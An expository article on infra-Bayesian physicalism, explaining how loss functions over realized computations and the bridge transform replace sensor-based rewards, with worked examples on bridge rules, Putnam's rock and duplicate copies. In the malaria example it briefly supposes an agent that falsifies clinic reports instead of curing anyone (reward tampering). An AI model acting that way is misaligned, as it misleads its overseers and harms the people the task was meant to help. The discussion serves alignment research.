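# Goals Defined over Computations in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism

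## Agents that are rewarded through a sensor, and what the alternative requires

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of how an agent, a system that learns about the world and makes plans, should form beliefs, hold goals and choose actions. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), published it with Alexander Appel in 2021. The agent tries to minimize a loss function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The outcomes are facts about which computations the universe runs and what those computations output. On this view, a person's suffering is a computation that the universe either runs or does not. Most mathematical work on agents instead starts with a reward that reaches the agent through its sensors.

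The theory grew out of infra-Bayesianism, a framework by the same two authors for agents that have no exactly correct model of their world. Kosoy explained that framework in March 2021 to Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. Infra-Bayesian physicalism was published late that year, and Kosoy discussed it with Filan the next April in episode 14 of the podcast (Filan, 2022). Marcus Ogren's revision, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, appeared on 2 April 2025 and lifted a restriction on the goals the theory allowed. The two authors have since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, though Ogren's revision used the older name.

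### The standard model of an ideal agent

The usual model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from experience how to collect reward. At each time step, the agent receives an observation from a fixed set O (such as the pixel values of a camera image) and picks an action from a fixed set A (such as signals to a motor). The sequence of actions and observations so far is a history. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given the actions and observations so far. The agent and the environment interact only through these actions and observations. The reward is a number that depends on the observations, and the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward.

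According to the reward hypothesis, everything people call a goal has this form, because having a goal means maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. The rest of this section focuses on the assumption that the agent receives the signal.

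Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the limiting case of this model. As Kosoy (2023) describes it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the agent begins in ignorance, updates on what it sees by Bayes' rule, prefers simple models of the world, and follows the plan with the greatest expected utility. The preference for simplicity comes from the Solomonoff prior, which treats every program for a universal computer as a hypothesis about the environment and gives a program of n bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down is therefore about a thousand times less likely at the start. No algorithm can implement AIXI because some of the programs in the prior never halt and, as Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo, there is no way to know which. AIXI would also not be safe if someone could build it, since everything would depend on the utility function. Its faults are still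 interesting because it is a model of what perfect agency might mean.

Agents of this kind, including AIXI, are called Cartesian agents, after Descartes's division between mind and matter. The agent is separate from its environment, and the two interact only through actions and observations.

### Goals about things out of sight

Suppose an agent's task is to reduce the number of people who have malaria. Nobody observes that number, and the agent sees only reports from clinics. In two possible worlds, the clinics report the same hundred cases. Those are all the cases in the first world, but in the second another nine hundred people are sick in villages that no clinic serves. A reward that depends only on the reports is the same in both, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first. The agent may also find it easier to change the reports than to cure anyone, which is the problem of reward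 tampering. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions the malaria example and also an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the observable universe, whether or not it sees them. Humans arguably also have goals about things they don't observe, since they care about sufferers they will never meet.

There is an obvious repair, which is to let the agent estimate. Write X for the possible states of the world, D for the possible records of what the agent does and sees, and U(x) for the utility of state x. Given a prior over pairs (x, d), define a new utility on records alone:

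$$U'(d) = E[\,U(x) \mid d\,]$$

Suppose U is minus the number of sick people. If the prior, given a hundred reported cases, assigns equal probability to the two worlds above, then U′ is −(0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1000), or −550. The agent can calculate U′ from what it observes, so the standard model applies again.

Kosoy's objections to this repair are not equally serious. Two of them concern what one can prove, so someone who wanted only a system that works tolerably in practice could disregard them. The first is that efficient learning, and proofs that it succeeds, require the utility function to be well-behaved in some way. An assumption that is natural for a head count may not make sense for U′, which mixes the head count with the prior, and one cannot tell whether it does from a theory that leaves out X. The second is that a proof that the agent does well by U′ is about an average over possible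 worlds, whereas the patients live in one of them. In the example, the average of −550 is wrong in both worlds.

The problem is more serious when we compare two agents. U′ is a function on the records of one particular agent. An agent with different sensors has a different D, and no natural prior covers all such spaces at once, so there is no definition of what it means for two agents to want the same thing. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build an AI that shares a person's goals. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* makes the same point, while granting that researchers have made substantial progress on unobserved rewards for Cartesian agents. The alternative gives goals a common domain, because every physicalist agent, meaning one that reasons and values as infra-Bayesian physicalism prescribes, has a loss function over the same kind of facts.

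### Bridge rules

Cartesian agents have a related difficulty with beliefs. A Cartesian hypothesis has to predict observations, but a physical theory describes fields or particles, so the laws of physics are not a hypothesis by themselves. They need bridge rules, which are extra laws that translate the state of the fields into the pixel values of this agent's camera, and the agent's motor signals back into changes in the fields. Even if the equations of physics are short and elegant, the translation is, as Kosoy put it to Filan, "something monstrous", and each bit needed to specify it lowers the hypothesis's probability under the Solomonoff prior.

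This conflicts with the reason for using a simplicity prior. Scientists favour simple theories because they expect the world to follow simple laws, and they measure simplicity in the theory's own terms, not by the length of the equations for the colours on somebody's retina. One can answer that the added length matters little, because Solomonoff induction needs only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes to catch up with any thousand-bit predictor, and perhaps a bridge rule is not much longer than that. Kosoy and Appel reply that added length can hurt practical learners far more. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of an agent that gets no reward until it types in a password of n bits. The password adds about n bits to the description of the environment, but the agent needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts to find it, so a twenty-bit password takes roughly a million tries. The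 example shows that a longer description can make learning impractical, but not that bridge rules in particular do so.

If somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera, every pixel goes black. One hypothesis the AI could hold is that physics works as usual until all the pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes. A physicist would find this absurd, because the laws of nature don't refer to any particular camera, and a law that did would have to pick that camera out from all the other matter in the universe. For a Cartesian agent, however, "all pixels black" is about as short as a description can be. If the exception takes ten bits to describe, the absurd hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the ordinary one. That ratio holds until the towel lands, because the two hypotheses agree on every observation before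 then. Filan pointed out that the new constant might even be a simpler number than the old one. A thousandth is a small weight, but there are many such hypotheses, one for each simple thing that might happen next, and on physical grounds each deserves almost no weight.

Kosoy and Appel also object that a Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot treat the fact that evolution explains its existence as evidence for evolution. They add that such an agent is prone to believe it lives in a simulation if whoever runs the simulation makes the bridge rules there shorter than the real ones.

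In infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses describe the universe from a bird's-eye view, with no mention of sensors. The agent knows its own source code. It uses an operation called the bridge transform to search the universe that a hypothesis describes for places where that code is running, and it expects to see the inputs the code receives there. This search replaces the bridge rules, but the approach requires the agent to reason about a universe that contains the agent itself, and about the outputs of programs it has not run.

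### Beliefs as sets of measures

A single probability distribution is a poor way to represent beliefs about a universe that contains the agent. Bayesian learning has general guarantees only when the truth is among the hypotheses, and an agent can work only with hypotheses that require less computation than the agent itself. A universe that contains the agent requires at least as much computation as the agent does. Kosoy told Filan that the agent is therefore too big to fit into its own hypothesis space.

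An agent's wrong beliefs about the part of the world it can't model can also spoil its beliefs about the rest. Kosoy's illustration is a world that consists of a sequence of bits, in which the even-numbered bits follow a rule that the agent can learn and the odd-numbered bits behave in a way that none of its hypotheses matches. For example, suppose the bits are independent, and each even bit has a 90% chance of being 0 while each odd bit has a one in three chance of being 1. Hypothesis A is exactly right about the even bits but treats the odd ones as fair coin flips. Hypothesis B wrongly gives each even bit an 80% chance of being 0, but happens to be closer on the odd bits, giving each a 40% chance of being 1. Bayes' rule scores each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the whole sequence, and B's better fit on the odd bits outweighs its error on the even ones. After ten thousand bits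 of each kind, the odds almost always favor B by more than a trillion to one, so the agent adopts B's wrong probability for the even bits even though A had the right one.

The infra-Bayesian remedy is a hypothesis that leaves the odd bits unconstrained. It consists of every distribution in which the even bits are 0 nine times in ten, whatever the odd bits are. This kind of uncertainty, in which the agent holds no single probability distribution, is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. The idea of using convex sets of distributions predates Kosoy and Appel's work and is used in mathematical economics. They applied it to reinforcement learning and generalised it.

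In infra-Bayesian physicalism the exact objects are as follows. Let X be a finite set of outcomes. A contribution θ gives each outcome a weight between 0 and 1, with a total of at most one, so it is a probability distribution from which some of the weight may be missing. An ultracontribution Θ is a non-empty set of contributions with these properties:

- it is closed (it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members);
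- it is convex (with any two members it contains every weighted average of them);
- it is downward closed (with any member it contains every contribution that is nowhere larger).

The agent scores a loss function L by its largest expected value over the set,

$$\Theta(L) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{x \in X} \theta(x)\,L(x),$$

and chooses the action for which this score is smallest.

Suppose, for example, that there will be either a storm or calm weather, and that the agent can go out or stay in. If it goes out, it loses 10 in a storm and 2 in calm weather. If it stays in, it loses 4 in a storm and 7 in calm weather, because it misses a fine day. The belief contains two contributions, plus those that convexity and downward closure add.

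| | Weight on storm | Weight on calm | Expected loss, going out | Expected loss, staying in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| θ₂ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Largest | | | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The agent stays in. If it had averaged the two contributions, the weights would have been 0.35 and 0.55, the expected losses would have been 4.6 for going out and 5.25 for staying in, and it would have gone out. The weights in θ₂ add up to only 0.8, and the missing 0.2 adds nothing to the expected loss. Although Θ contains infinitely many contributions, checking these two is enough, because a weighted average of them cannot have a larger expected loss than the worse of the two, and reducing the weights cannot raise it as long as no loss is negative.

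The idea of missing weight comes from the problem of learning. An agent that holds a set of ordinary probability distributions and updates each one separately on new evidence can end up rejecting the plan it had judged best beforehand. Kosoy and Appel introduced objects more general than probability distributions to get an update rule without this defect.

The agent takes the maximum only within each hypothesis, which is a set of this kind. It weights the hypotheses by a prior that favours simple ones, so it is not pessimistic about everything. If the real environment lies anywhere inside the set, the agent's expected loss is no greater than the score on which it based its choice, a guarantee that averaging over the set would not give.

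Physicalist agents also need Knightian uncertainty about computations. To find out whether a universe runs a program, the agent compares how the physical world would look if the program's output were 0 with how it would look if the output were 1. An agent that is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 has no other answer to compare. If the agent's belief is a single distribution, the test is useless because more or less every program counts as running all the time.

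## A loss function over which computations run and what they output

To compare the outputs a program might give, the agent must represent them all, including the wrong ones. The formalism starts with a finite set R of programs and a finite set Σ of possible outputs. A computational universe y assigns an output from Σ to every program in R, and Γ is the set of all computational universes. Only one of them is correct, but an agent that has not run the programs can't tell which, so it considers them all.

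Some programs never halt and so have no output. Kosoy told Filan that this turned out not to matter. Every y still assigns such a program a made-up output, which no evidence can contradict because nobody will ever see the program finish.

### Two programs

For two programs, p and q, that each output 0 or 1, Γ has four elements: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first digit is p's output and the second is q's.

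An element of Γ lists what the programs output, whether or not anything in the universe runs them. The set of realized facts, α, records what the universe runs. It is a subset of Γ that contains all the computational universes that are physically indistinguishable. Suppose that both programs output 1, so y is 11. A computer runs p and prints a 1, and nothing runs q. The printout rules out 00 and 01. The physical world would be the same if q output 0, so 10 and 11 both remain, and α is {10, 11}.

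A program is realized if its output is the same throughout α. Here are four of the sets that are possible when y is 11:

| α | What the physical world fixes | Realized programs |
|---|---|---|
| {11} | p outputs 1 and q outputs 1 | both |
| {10, 11} | p outputs 1 | p |
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | nothing | neither |
| {00, 11} | p and q have the same output | neither |

A smaller set means that more is realized. The last row is a case of partial realization. This could happen if q is a rewritten version of p, and a programmer proves on paper that the two must agree but never runs either. The physical world then contains the fact that they agree, but not either output. A single program can also be partly realized if it has more than two possible outputs. For example, a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 is partly realized if the physical world rules out 0 and leaves the other two open.

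Such cases are common. Of the eight subsets of Γ that contain 11, four correspond to a list of which programs run (both, only p, only q, or neither). The other four specify only some relation between the outputs. For example, {01, 10, 11} specifies only that at least one output is 1. So "which computations the universe runs" is a convenient simplification of what α records.

The loss function takes both objects as its input:

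$$L : \{(y, \alpha) : y \in \alpha \subseteq \Gamma\} \to \mathbb{R}$$

y must belong to α because the physical world can't rule out the programs' actual outputs. With two programs, 32 pairs meet this condition, since each of the four computational universes belongs to eight subsets. A goal is then a list of 32 numbers. With ten programs of this kind, the number of pairs has 311 digits. Nobody could write down a realistic agent's goal as a list, so in practice L has to be a rule that calculates the loss from the pair.

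### Why the loss depends on both

Suppose that p simulates a particular woman at a concert and outputs 1 if she enjoys it. The output of p is 1 in y whether or not she ever has such an evening, so a loss that depended on y alone would be the same in a universe with the concert and in an empty one. An agent that wants her to have the evening needs α. Its loss could be 0 when p is realized and 1 when it isn't, which makes L(11, {10, 11}) equal to 0 and L(11, Γ) equal to 1. (Why anyone should value a computation in this way is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

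The reason L needs y is harder to see. If p is realized, every element of α has the same output for p, so α already contains that output. A goal such as "p runs and outputs 1" therefore depends on α alone. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the theory to a simple agent making quantum measurements, and the loss it uses also depends on α alone.

The other argument matters for goals about programs whose output the physical world does not determine. Let q be a man's response to the offer of a bribe, with 1 for refusing and 0 for accepting, and suppose that nobody ever offers him one. He may still want to be the sort of person who would refuse. His loss is then 0 at (11, {10, 11}) and 1 at (10, {10, 11}), although α is the same in both. He can therefore state this goal, but whether he could do anything about it depends on how the theory evaluates policies.

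In the original theory, a loss function on these pairs must satisfy the monotonicity principle, which requires that realizing more computations never increases the loss when y is held fixed. All the examples in this section satisfy it.

### The bridge transform

An agent doesn't observe α directly, so it must infer which computations are realized from its hypotheses about physics. A hypothesis consists of a finite set Φ of physical states, each of which can describe the whole history of a universe, and an ultracontribution Θ on pairs (y, x), where x is a state in Φ. Θ is thus a joint belief about computations and physics. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a program running on an ordinary computer. The user doesn't know what the program will output or which number will appear on the screen, but knows that the two will be the same. That connection is the evidence that the computer is running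 the program.

The bridge transform turns Θ into Br(Θ), an ultracontribution on triples (y, α, x). A contribution θ on these triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it satisfies two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y belongs to α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ belongs to Θ, where

$$\theta_s(y', x) = \sum_{\alpha \ni y'} \ \sum_{y \,:\, s(y) = y'} \theta(y, \alpha, x).$$

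To check the second condition, we change the outputs in each weighted triple from y to s(y), leaving α and the physical state as they were. If s(y) is not in α, we discard that triple's weight. We then drop α, and the remaining weighting over outputs and physical states must be one that the agent already considered possible.

The condition is needed because α should contain only computational universes that are indistinguishable given the physical state. If y and y′ are both in α, it should be possible to replace y with y′ without changing the physical state, so outputs may vary freely as long as the facts in α are preserved. If Θ doesn't allow y′ with that physical state, the state carries information about which of the two is correct, and α is too large.

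The transform does not change the agent's original beliefs, because forgetting α turns Br(Θ) back into exactly Θ. When s is the identity, the second condition implies that forgetting α turns any member of Br(Θ) into a member of Θ. For the other direction, *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i* takes any contribution in Θ and attaches to each y the set {y}, in which everything is realized. The result always satisfies both conditions, so Br(Θ) exists for every Θ and every contribution in Θ comes from one of its members.

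### A lamp that depends on a program

Suppose there is one program, with output 0 or 1, and a lamp that shows green or red. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. It does have probabilities for the lamp, given the output:

| | Green | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the program outputs 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| If the program outputs 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

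To judge whether this universe runs the program, the agent compares the first two rows. Kosoy told Filan that the program certainly runs if the two distributions have no states in common, and that otherwise the probability depends on how much they overlap. The overlap here is 0.4, the total of the bottom row. The total variation distance, the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are, is one minus the overlap, or 0.6.

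The definition gives the same answer. The program is unrealized when α is {0, 1}, so we want to know how much weight a member of Br(Θ) can put on that set. We start with the triples where α is {0, 1} and the lamp is green. Let s be the function that changes every output to 1. Because 1 is in α, all of the triples' weight moves to the pair "output 1, green". Θ gives that pair at most 0.3, so their weight is at most 0.3. For red, the function that changes every output to 0 moves all the weight to "output 0, red", which Θ gives at most 0.1. The total weight on {0, 1} is therefore at most 0.4.

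This contribution reaches the limit:

| y | α | Lamp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} | green | 0.3 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | red | 0.1 |
| 0 | {0} | green | 0.6 |

All the weight is on output 0, so only what s does to 0 matters. If s leaves 0 unchanged, forgetting α gives 0.9 for green and 0.1 for red, which is the agent's own distribution for output 0. If s changes 0 to 1, the last row disappears because 1 is not in {0}, leaving 0.3 for green and 0.1 for red. These add up to only 0.4, but neither exceeds the agent's probability for output 1 (0.3 and 0.7), so the result still belongs to Θ, which is downward closed. This step would fail if the belief contained only full probability distributions.

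Now give the agent a loss of 1 if the program is not run and 0 if it is. Its worst-case expected loss is then

$$\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)(L) = 0.4.$$

To picture this number, suppose that with probability 0.4 the lamp ignores the program and is green three times out of four, and that with probability 0.6 it displays the output exactly, green for 0 and red for 1. The lamp is then green with probability 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 = 0.9 when the program outputs 0, and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 when it outputs 1, which are the probabilities we started with. *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i* shows that a split of this kind always exists, and that no split can make the lamp depend on the program with a probability below the total variation distance. The probability can be higher, because the lamp might always depend on the program, through faulty wiring. The agent's evidence is therefore compatible with any probability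 from 0.6 to 1 that the program runs, and an agent that wants it to run plans for the worst case, 0.6.

An agent that wanted the program not to run would always have to plan for a probability of 1 that it runs, which is the source of the monotonicity principle. For the same reason, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the highest probability that an agent with a given history is not realized, because the highest probability that it is realized is always 1 and so carries no information.

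In the lamp example, the transform gives the wrong answer if the agent is already certain of the output. Suppose the agent is sure that the output is 0, and that the lamp has no connection to the program. Changing 0 to 1 would move any weight on α = {0, 1} to output 1, to which Θ gives no weight. The transform therefore counts the program as realized, although nothing physical depends on it. For an unconnected lamp, the largest weight on "unrealized" should be 1. It is only 0.5 if the agent gives each output a probability of one half, but it is 1 under complete Knightian uncertainty.

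Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the idea of freely varying the outputs did not lead them to the definition, and they defend it mostly by its mathematical properties. Its weakest point is probably the phrase "every function s". For p and q there are 256 functions from Γ to itself, and most of them have nothing to do with changing the output of one program or the other. One of them, for example, exchanges 00 with 11 and leaves 01 and 10 alone. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* remarks that using all of them "doesn't feel fully principled as of now". That paper's results mainly require that the functions can take any computational universe to any other, so they might still hold if the definition changed. The calculation for the lamp would also hold, as long as the new definition still allowed changing the output from 0 to 1 and back.

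### One domain for every agent's goals

A real agent would have many hypotheses, and each can have its own set Φ. One might describe the lamp by its colour and another by the positions of its atoms. The agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, forgets the physical states, and only then averages the results, using its prior probability ζᵢ for hypothesis i:

$$\Lambda = \sum_i \zeta_i \,\mathrm{pr}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i)$$

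Here pr stands for forgetting x, and Λ is an ultracontribution on pairs (y, α), which L takes as input. If the agent assigns probability 0.75 to the lamp hypothesis above and 0.25 to one in which nothing depends on the program, its expected loss is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.55.

The order of these steps matters. Suppose that under one hypothesis the lamp is green exactly when the output is 0, and under another it is green exactly when the output is 1. The program certainly runs under both, so the loss for not running it is 0. But if the agent first averaged the two hypotheses with equal weight, it would lose the information about which colour stands for which output, and the lamp would be green half the time whatever the output. The program would then look as if it might not be running, and the loss would rise to 1.

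Once the agent has forgotten the physical states, nothing in the domain of L refers to a particular theory of physics or to the agent's sensors or motors. Consider a nurse who watches over patients and an AI that receives only their written records. If their goals were defined on observations, we could not say that the two want the same thing. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises this objection. If both are physicalist agents, each has a loss function on pairs (y, α), and they want the same thing if the two functions are equal or one is a positive multiple of the other, since multiplying all losses by the same positive number changes no choice. Both loss functions must be defined over the same set of programs, but this can be any set large enough to include the programs that either the nurse or the AI cares about.

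If Alice and an AI each want to be happy, they have different goals under this definition, which is easy to miss in ordinary language because the same words describe both. Alice's loss function refers to the program that is Alice and the AI's refers to the program that is the AI, so they are different functions on the same domain. An AI that shared Alice's goal would have her loss function, which refers to her program.

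Two agents with the same loss function may choose differently if their beliefs differ. A physicalist agent's beliefs also affect which computations it counts as realized. As in the example of the unconnected lamp, an agent certain of a program's output counts the program as realized, whereas an agent with no idea of the output may not. The two agents could agree about every physical event and still disagree about α, and so about how large the loss is.

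Kosoy and Appel suggest a solution. The first agent is part of the physical world, so when it learns the output, it stores that knowledge physically, in a brain or a memory chip. A second agent that knew this, and trusted the first to reason well, would have to agree that the physical world now fixes the output. The argument is plausible for agents that know a lot about each other. But it needs a theorem establishing when two physicalist agents must come to agree about which computations are realized, which Kosoy and Appel listed as an open problem when they published the theory.

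## Computationalism as a theory of value

Kosoy and Appel describe their position as computationalist, meaning that value belongs to the computations that physical processes realize and physical states have none of their own. On this view, a hospital matters because of the computations running in the heads of the people inside it. The formalism allows no other position because its loss function takes only the pair (y, α) as input, though this does not show that the position is correct. Kosoy said in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that people may find the view objectionable or liberating.

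"Computationalism" more often refers to a thesis about the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes it as the view that cognition is a kind of computation, so the computations a brain performs explain its owner's behavior. A person can accept that and still reject the thesis about value, for instance by holding that brains compute but that only living things can fare well or badly. The reverse is also possible, since an agent that cares only about diamonds can value the computations that simulate them without believing that diamonds have minds.

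Ogren's 2025 revision of the theory starts from the stronger, metaphysical claim that whether a thing exists depends on whether a particular computation is instantiated anywhere in the universe, in any way. If that is true, the thesis about value more or less follows, because whatever has value presumably exists. But the thesis doesn't require the metaphysical claim. Someone can believe that mountains exist whether or not anything computes them, and still agree that nothing about a mountain matters except the computations it realizes.

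### From a common domain to a claim about what matters

Kosoy and Appel's case for the thesis is spread over several remarks. Put together, it has these premises:

1. An agent can have goals about things that it never observes.
2. The agent must be able to evaluate its goal under every hypothesis, although each hypothesis describes the physical world in its own terms.
3. Rules that translate each physical description into the terms of the goal are unacceptable, because they are bridge rules again.
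4. Programs and their possible outputs are the same under every hypothesis.
5. For everything the agent cares about, there is a program such that running the program amounts to having the thing.

Most of this is technical. A goal must make sense under every hypothesis because of how the agent averages its hypotheses, and this requirement matters most when the agent's theory of physics changes. The objection to translation rules is that they are complex. Kosoy told Filan that people care about large, complicated objects rather than quarks. A goal stated in physical terms would therefore need rules for finding those objects among the quarks, and these rules would be as complex as the ones that find an agent's camera. Every hypothesis has the same programs by construction, because the formalism fixes Γ before it introduces any hypothesis.

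A reader with no ethical views could accept the argument so far. It would establish that computations are a convenient domain for goals and that the obvious alternative has serious faults. But it is an argument by elimination, so someone may still think of another candidate.

The last premise is an ethical claim. Kosoy's example is an agent that wants paperclips. To be a physicalist, it must pick some model of physics in which "paperclip" has a definition, and then count a computation that simulates a universe full of paperclips as what it wanted. This seems to replace the agent's original goal with a different one. Treating a simulation as the real thing is more plausible for pleasure and pain, since many people already believe that running the right program is enough to produce them. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human values mostly suit this approach, because most of what we value is defined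 in terms of people and their relationships, and they imagine a loss function built on the "theory of people" implicit in our brains. Their suggestion seems right for friendship and justice, but less clearly right for wilderness or truth.

### Rocks that run every program

A theory that places all value in running programs needs some fact about which programs run. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton (a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them), which would make such facts trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a rock that warms up in the morning sun, from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we pair T and T+2 with 0, and T+1 and T+3 with 1, the rock has gone through the sequence 0101 and so has "run" a machine that alternates between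 0 and 1. The same method works for longer programs, using a longer table of pairings. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, as Shagrir recounts in *Computation Implementation Cognition*.

If Putnam were right, every rock would run the computations for both the happiest life and the most miserable one. The set α would be the same whatever anyone did, so no goal about computations could favour one action over another.

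Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails and that philosophers need a better account of implementation. In his account, the pairing must hold for the sequences that could have happened as well as the one that did. A machine in state 0 would go to state 1 at any time of day, whereas a rock at temperature T gets warmer in the morning and cooler in the evening. Chalmers also requires separate parts of the physical system to correspond to separate parts of the computation, so a single temperature can't implement a complicated program.

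A weaker form of the objection survives this. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argued that over a finite time every open system still implements the trace of an automaton, which is the series of states the automaton passes through in one run. This raises the question of whether anything beyond the trace could matter. Suppose a simulated person is in pain for one second. Some parts of the machine would have been used only if the input had been different, and they do nothing during that second. It would be strange if removing those parts stopped the pain.

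The bridge transform also relies on counterfactuals, but where Chalmers imagines the rock in another state, Kosoy and Appel imagine the program having another output. Suppose a program p outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. The rock's temperature depends on the sunlight and on the heat capacity of stone, so it rises in the same way for either output. The calculation doesn't use Putnam's table. It compares the distributions for the two outputs, which overlap completely, so the agent has no reason from the rock's behavior to count p as running.

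Making the table for a real program, however, usually means running the program, because somebody has to know which states it passes through. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* illustrates this with a list of consecutive integers. One can pair step N of any machine's run with the integer N, but the pairing only lists the steps. When the table is made by running the program, the program does run by Kosoy and Appel's test, on the computer used to make the table.

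The test for whether a program has run also handles traces fairly well. If a machine plays back a recording of an earlier run, the recording depends on what the program does, but the program had already run by then, so the playback adds nothing. If a random number generator happens to print the same series of states as the program, the printout doesn't count as a run, because it would have been the same even if the program had behaved differently. Idle parts of a machine make no difference unless removing them changes whether the physical world depends on the program's output.

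The drawback is that the test considers only outputs. In the concert example, the program's only output is whether the woman enjoys the evening. Suppose a friend who knows her taste writes "she would love it" on a slip of paper. If the friend's judgment is reliable, what is on the paper depends on the program's output, so the program counts as running even though there has been no concert, real or simulated. Choosing a program with a much more detailed output, such as a full record of her brain activity, avoids this problem because no friend could write that down. But then much of the ethical judgment goes into choosing the program, and the bridge transform doesn't help with that choice.

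Shagrir raises a different problem for Chalmers's account, that one physical system may implement several automata at once. If a mind is whatever automaton a brain implements, it is then unclear which mind the brain has. This is less of a problem for a theory of value, since α can contain the facts about all the automata and the loss function can take account of each.

### Whether "running" depends on what the agent believes

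The rock causes no trouble only because the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program. A short calculation shows why, as Kosoy has remarked, more or less all programs count as running under ordinary probabilities. Suppose that the agent's belief is a single distribution, which gives output j the probability P(j), and let θ be any member of the bridge transform. If we change every output to j, then all the weight on cases where α contains j moves to j. By the definition of the transform, that weight can be at most P(j):

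$$\theta(j \in \alpha) \le P(j) \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_j \theta(j \in \alpha) \le 1.$$

When θ has a total weight of one, the sum is the average number of elements in α. Since α always has at least one element, it must have exactly one, so the program runs. The argument uses nothing about the physical world, so an agent with ordinary probabilities for the outputs of programs would reach something close to Putnam's conclusion even without the rock.

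Which computations count as running therefore depends on an agent's beliefs. Some of this dependence is harmless, since two people with different evidence about a computer will disagree about what it is running, as they might about anything else. The dependence on mathematical beliefs is more worrying. An agent already certain of exactly how a simulated prisoner would respond to torture would count the torture as having happened, even in a universe where nobody had simulated it.

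Kosoy and Appel's answer, that an agent's knowledge is part of the physical world, works well for this example. Nobody could be certain of such a detailed output without in effect running the program, in which case the torture did happen. Kosoy accepts that the universe is always running "2 + 2", but this hardly matters because nobody cares whether it does. The danger is an agent whose designers made it certain of an elaborate program's output without any computation behind that certainty. The agent would be wrong about what runs, and no later observation of the physical world would correct it. The theory therefore needs a prior under which the agent starts out ignorant about programs, and Kosoy and Appel have yet to define one fully.

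### Exact copies count once

Because α is a set of computational universes, it does not record how many times a program runs. If one server runs a program that simulates a contented person, and seventy-nine other servers then run the same program with the same input, α does not change.

Kosoy accepts this, arguing that the number of copies is not well defined. Two servers in different rooms might seem to be running two copies of an AI. If we move them into the same room, there are presumably still two. We could then replace them with one machine that computes every byte twice, in case a cosmic ray corrupts one of the results, or with one that just has thicker wires. It is hard to say at which of these steps two copies become one.

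Nick Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion from cases of this kind. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), he argued that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, and that in intermediate cases the number can be fractional. His view needs a rule for how the number depends on how separate the brains are. Kosoy's view needs no such rule, but it faces one of Bostrom's arguments for counting both brains. If the universe is so large that every possible human experience occurs somewhere, and duplicates add nothing, then nobody can increase or reduce the suffering in the world.

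Uncertainty about the size of the universe gives a physicalist agent a partial reply. Suppose it assigns probability 0.9 to a large universe where everything runs anyway, and 0.1 to a small one where a certain good life will run only if the agent helps. The loss in the large universe is 0 whatever the agent does, while the loss in the small one is 0 if it helps and 1 if it doesn't. The expected loss is 0 if it helps and 0.1 if it doesn't, so it helps. The 0.9 probability of the large universe shrinks every difference in expected loss between actions by the same factor of ten, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Kosoy and Appel note more generally that hypotheses with too many copies have little influence on the choice of policy. The reply fails if the agent ever becomes certain that the universe is large, since it would then be indifferent to everything.

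Almost exact copies are also treated oddly. A million identical simulations of a person count as one, but if each remembers a different telephone number, they are a million different computations. These near-copies don't have to count a million times, because L can be any function of the pair and could give very similar programs little extra weight. The formalism only rules out counting exact copies separately.

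Even that restriction is weaker than it sounds. One of Kosoy and Appel's examples is an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells in which a glider is a small moving pattern. The agent can count identical gliders because they occupy different places in the history of a single grid. Similarly, an agent could care about a program that simulates a whole town and count two identical residents as two, though two separate runs of the program would still count once. Whoever writes such a loss function has to decide what makes them two residents rather than one, which is the same problem the thick wires raised.

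### Value across the branches of a quantum measurement

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with two possible results leaves two branches, each with a copy of the experimenter. The copies have seen different results, so they are different computations, and α can record both. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* works out what an agent should expect in this situation.

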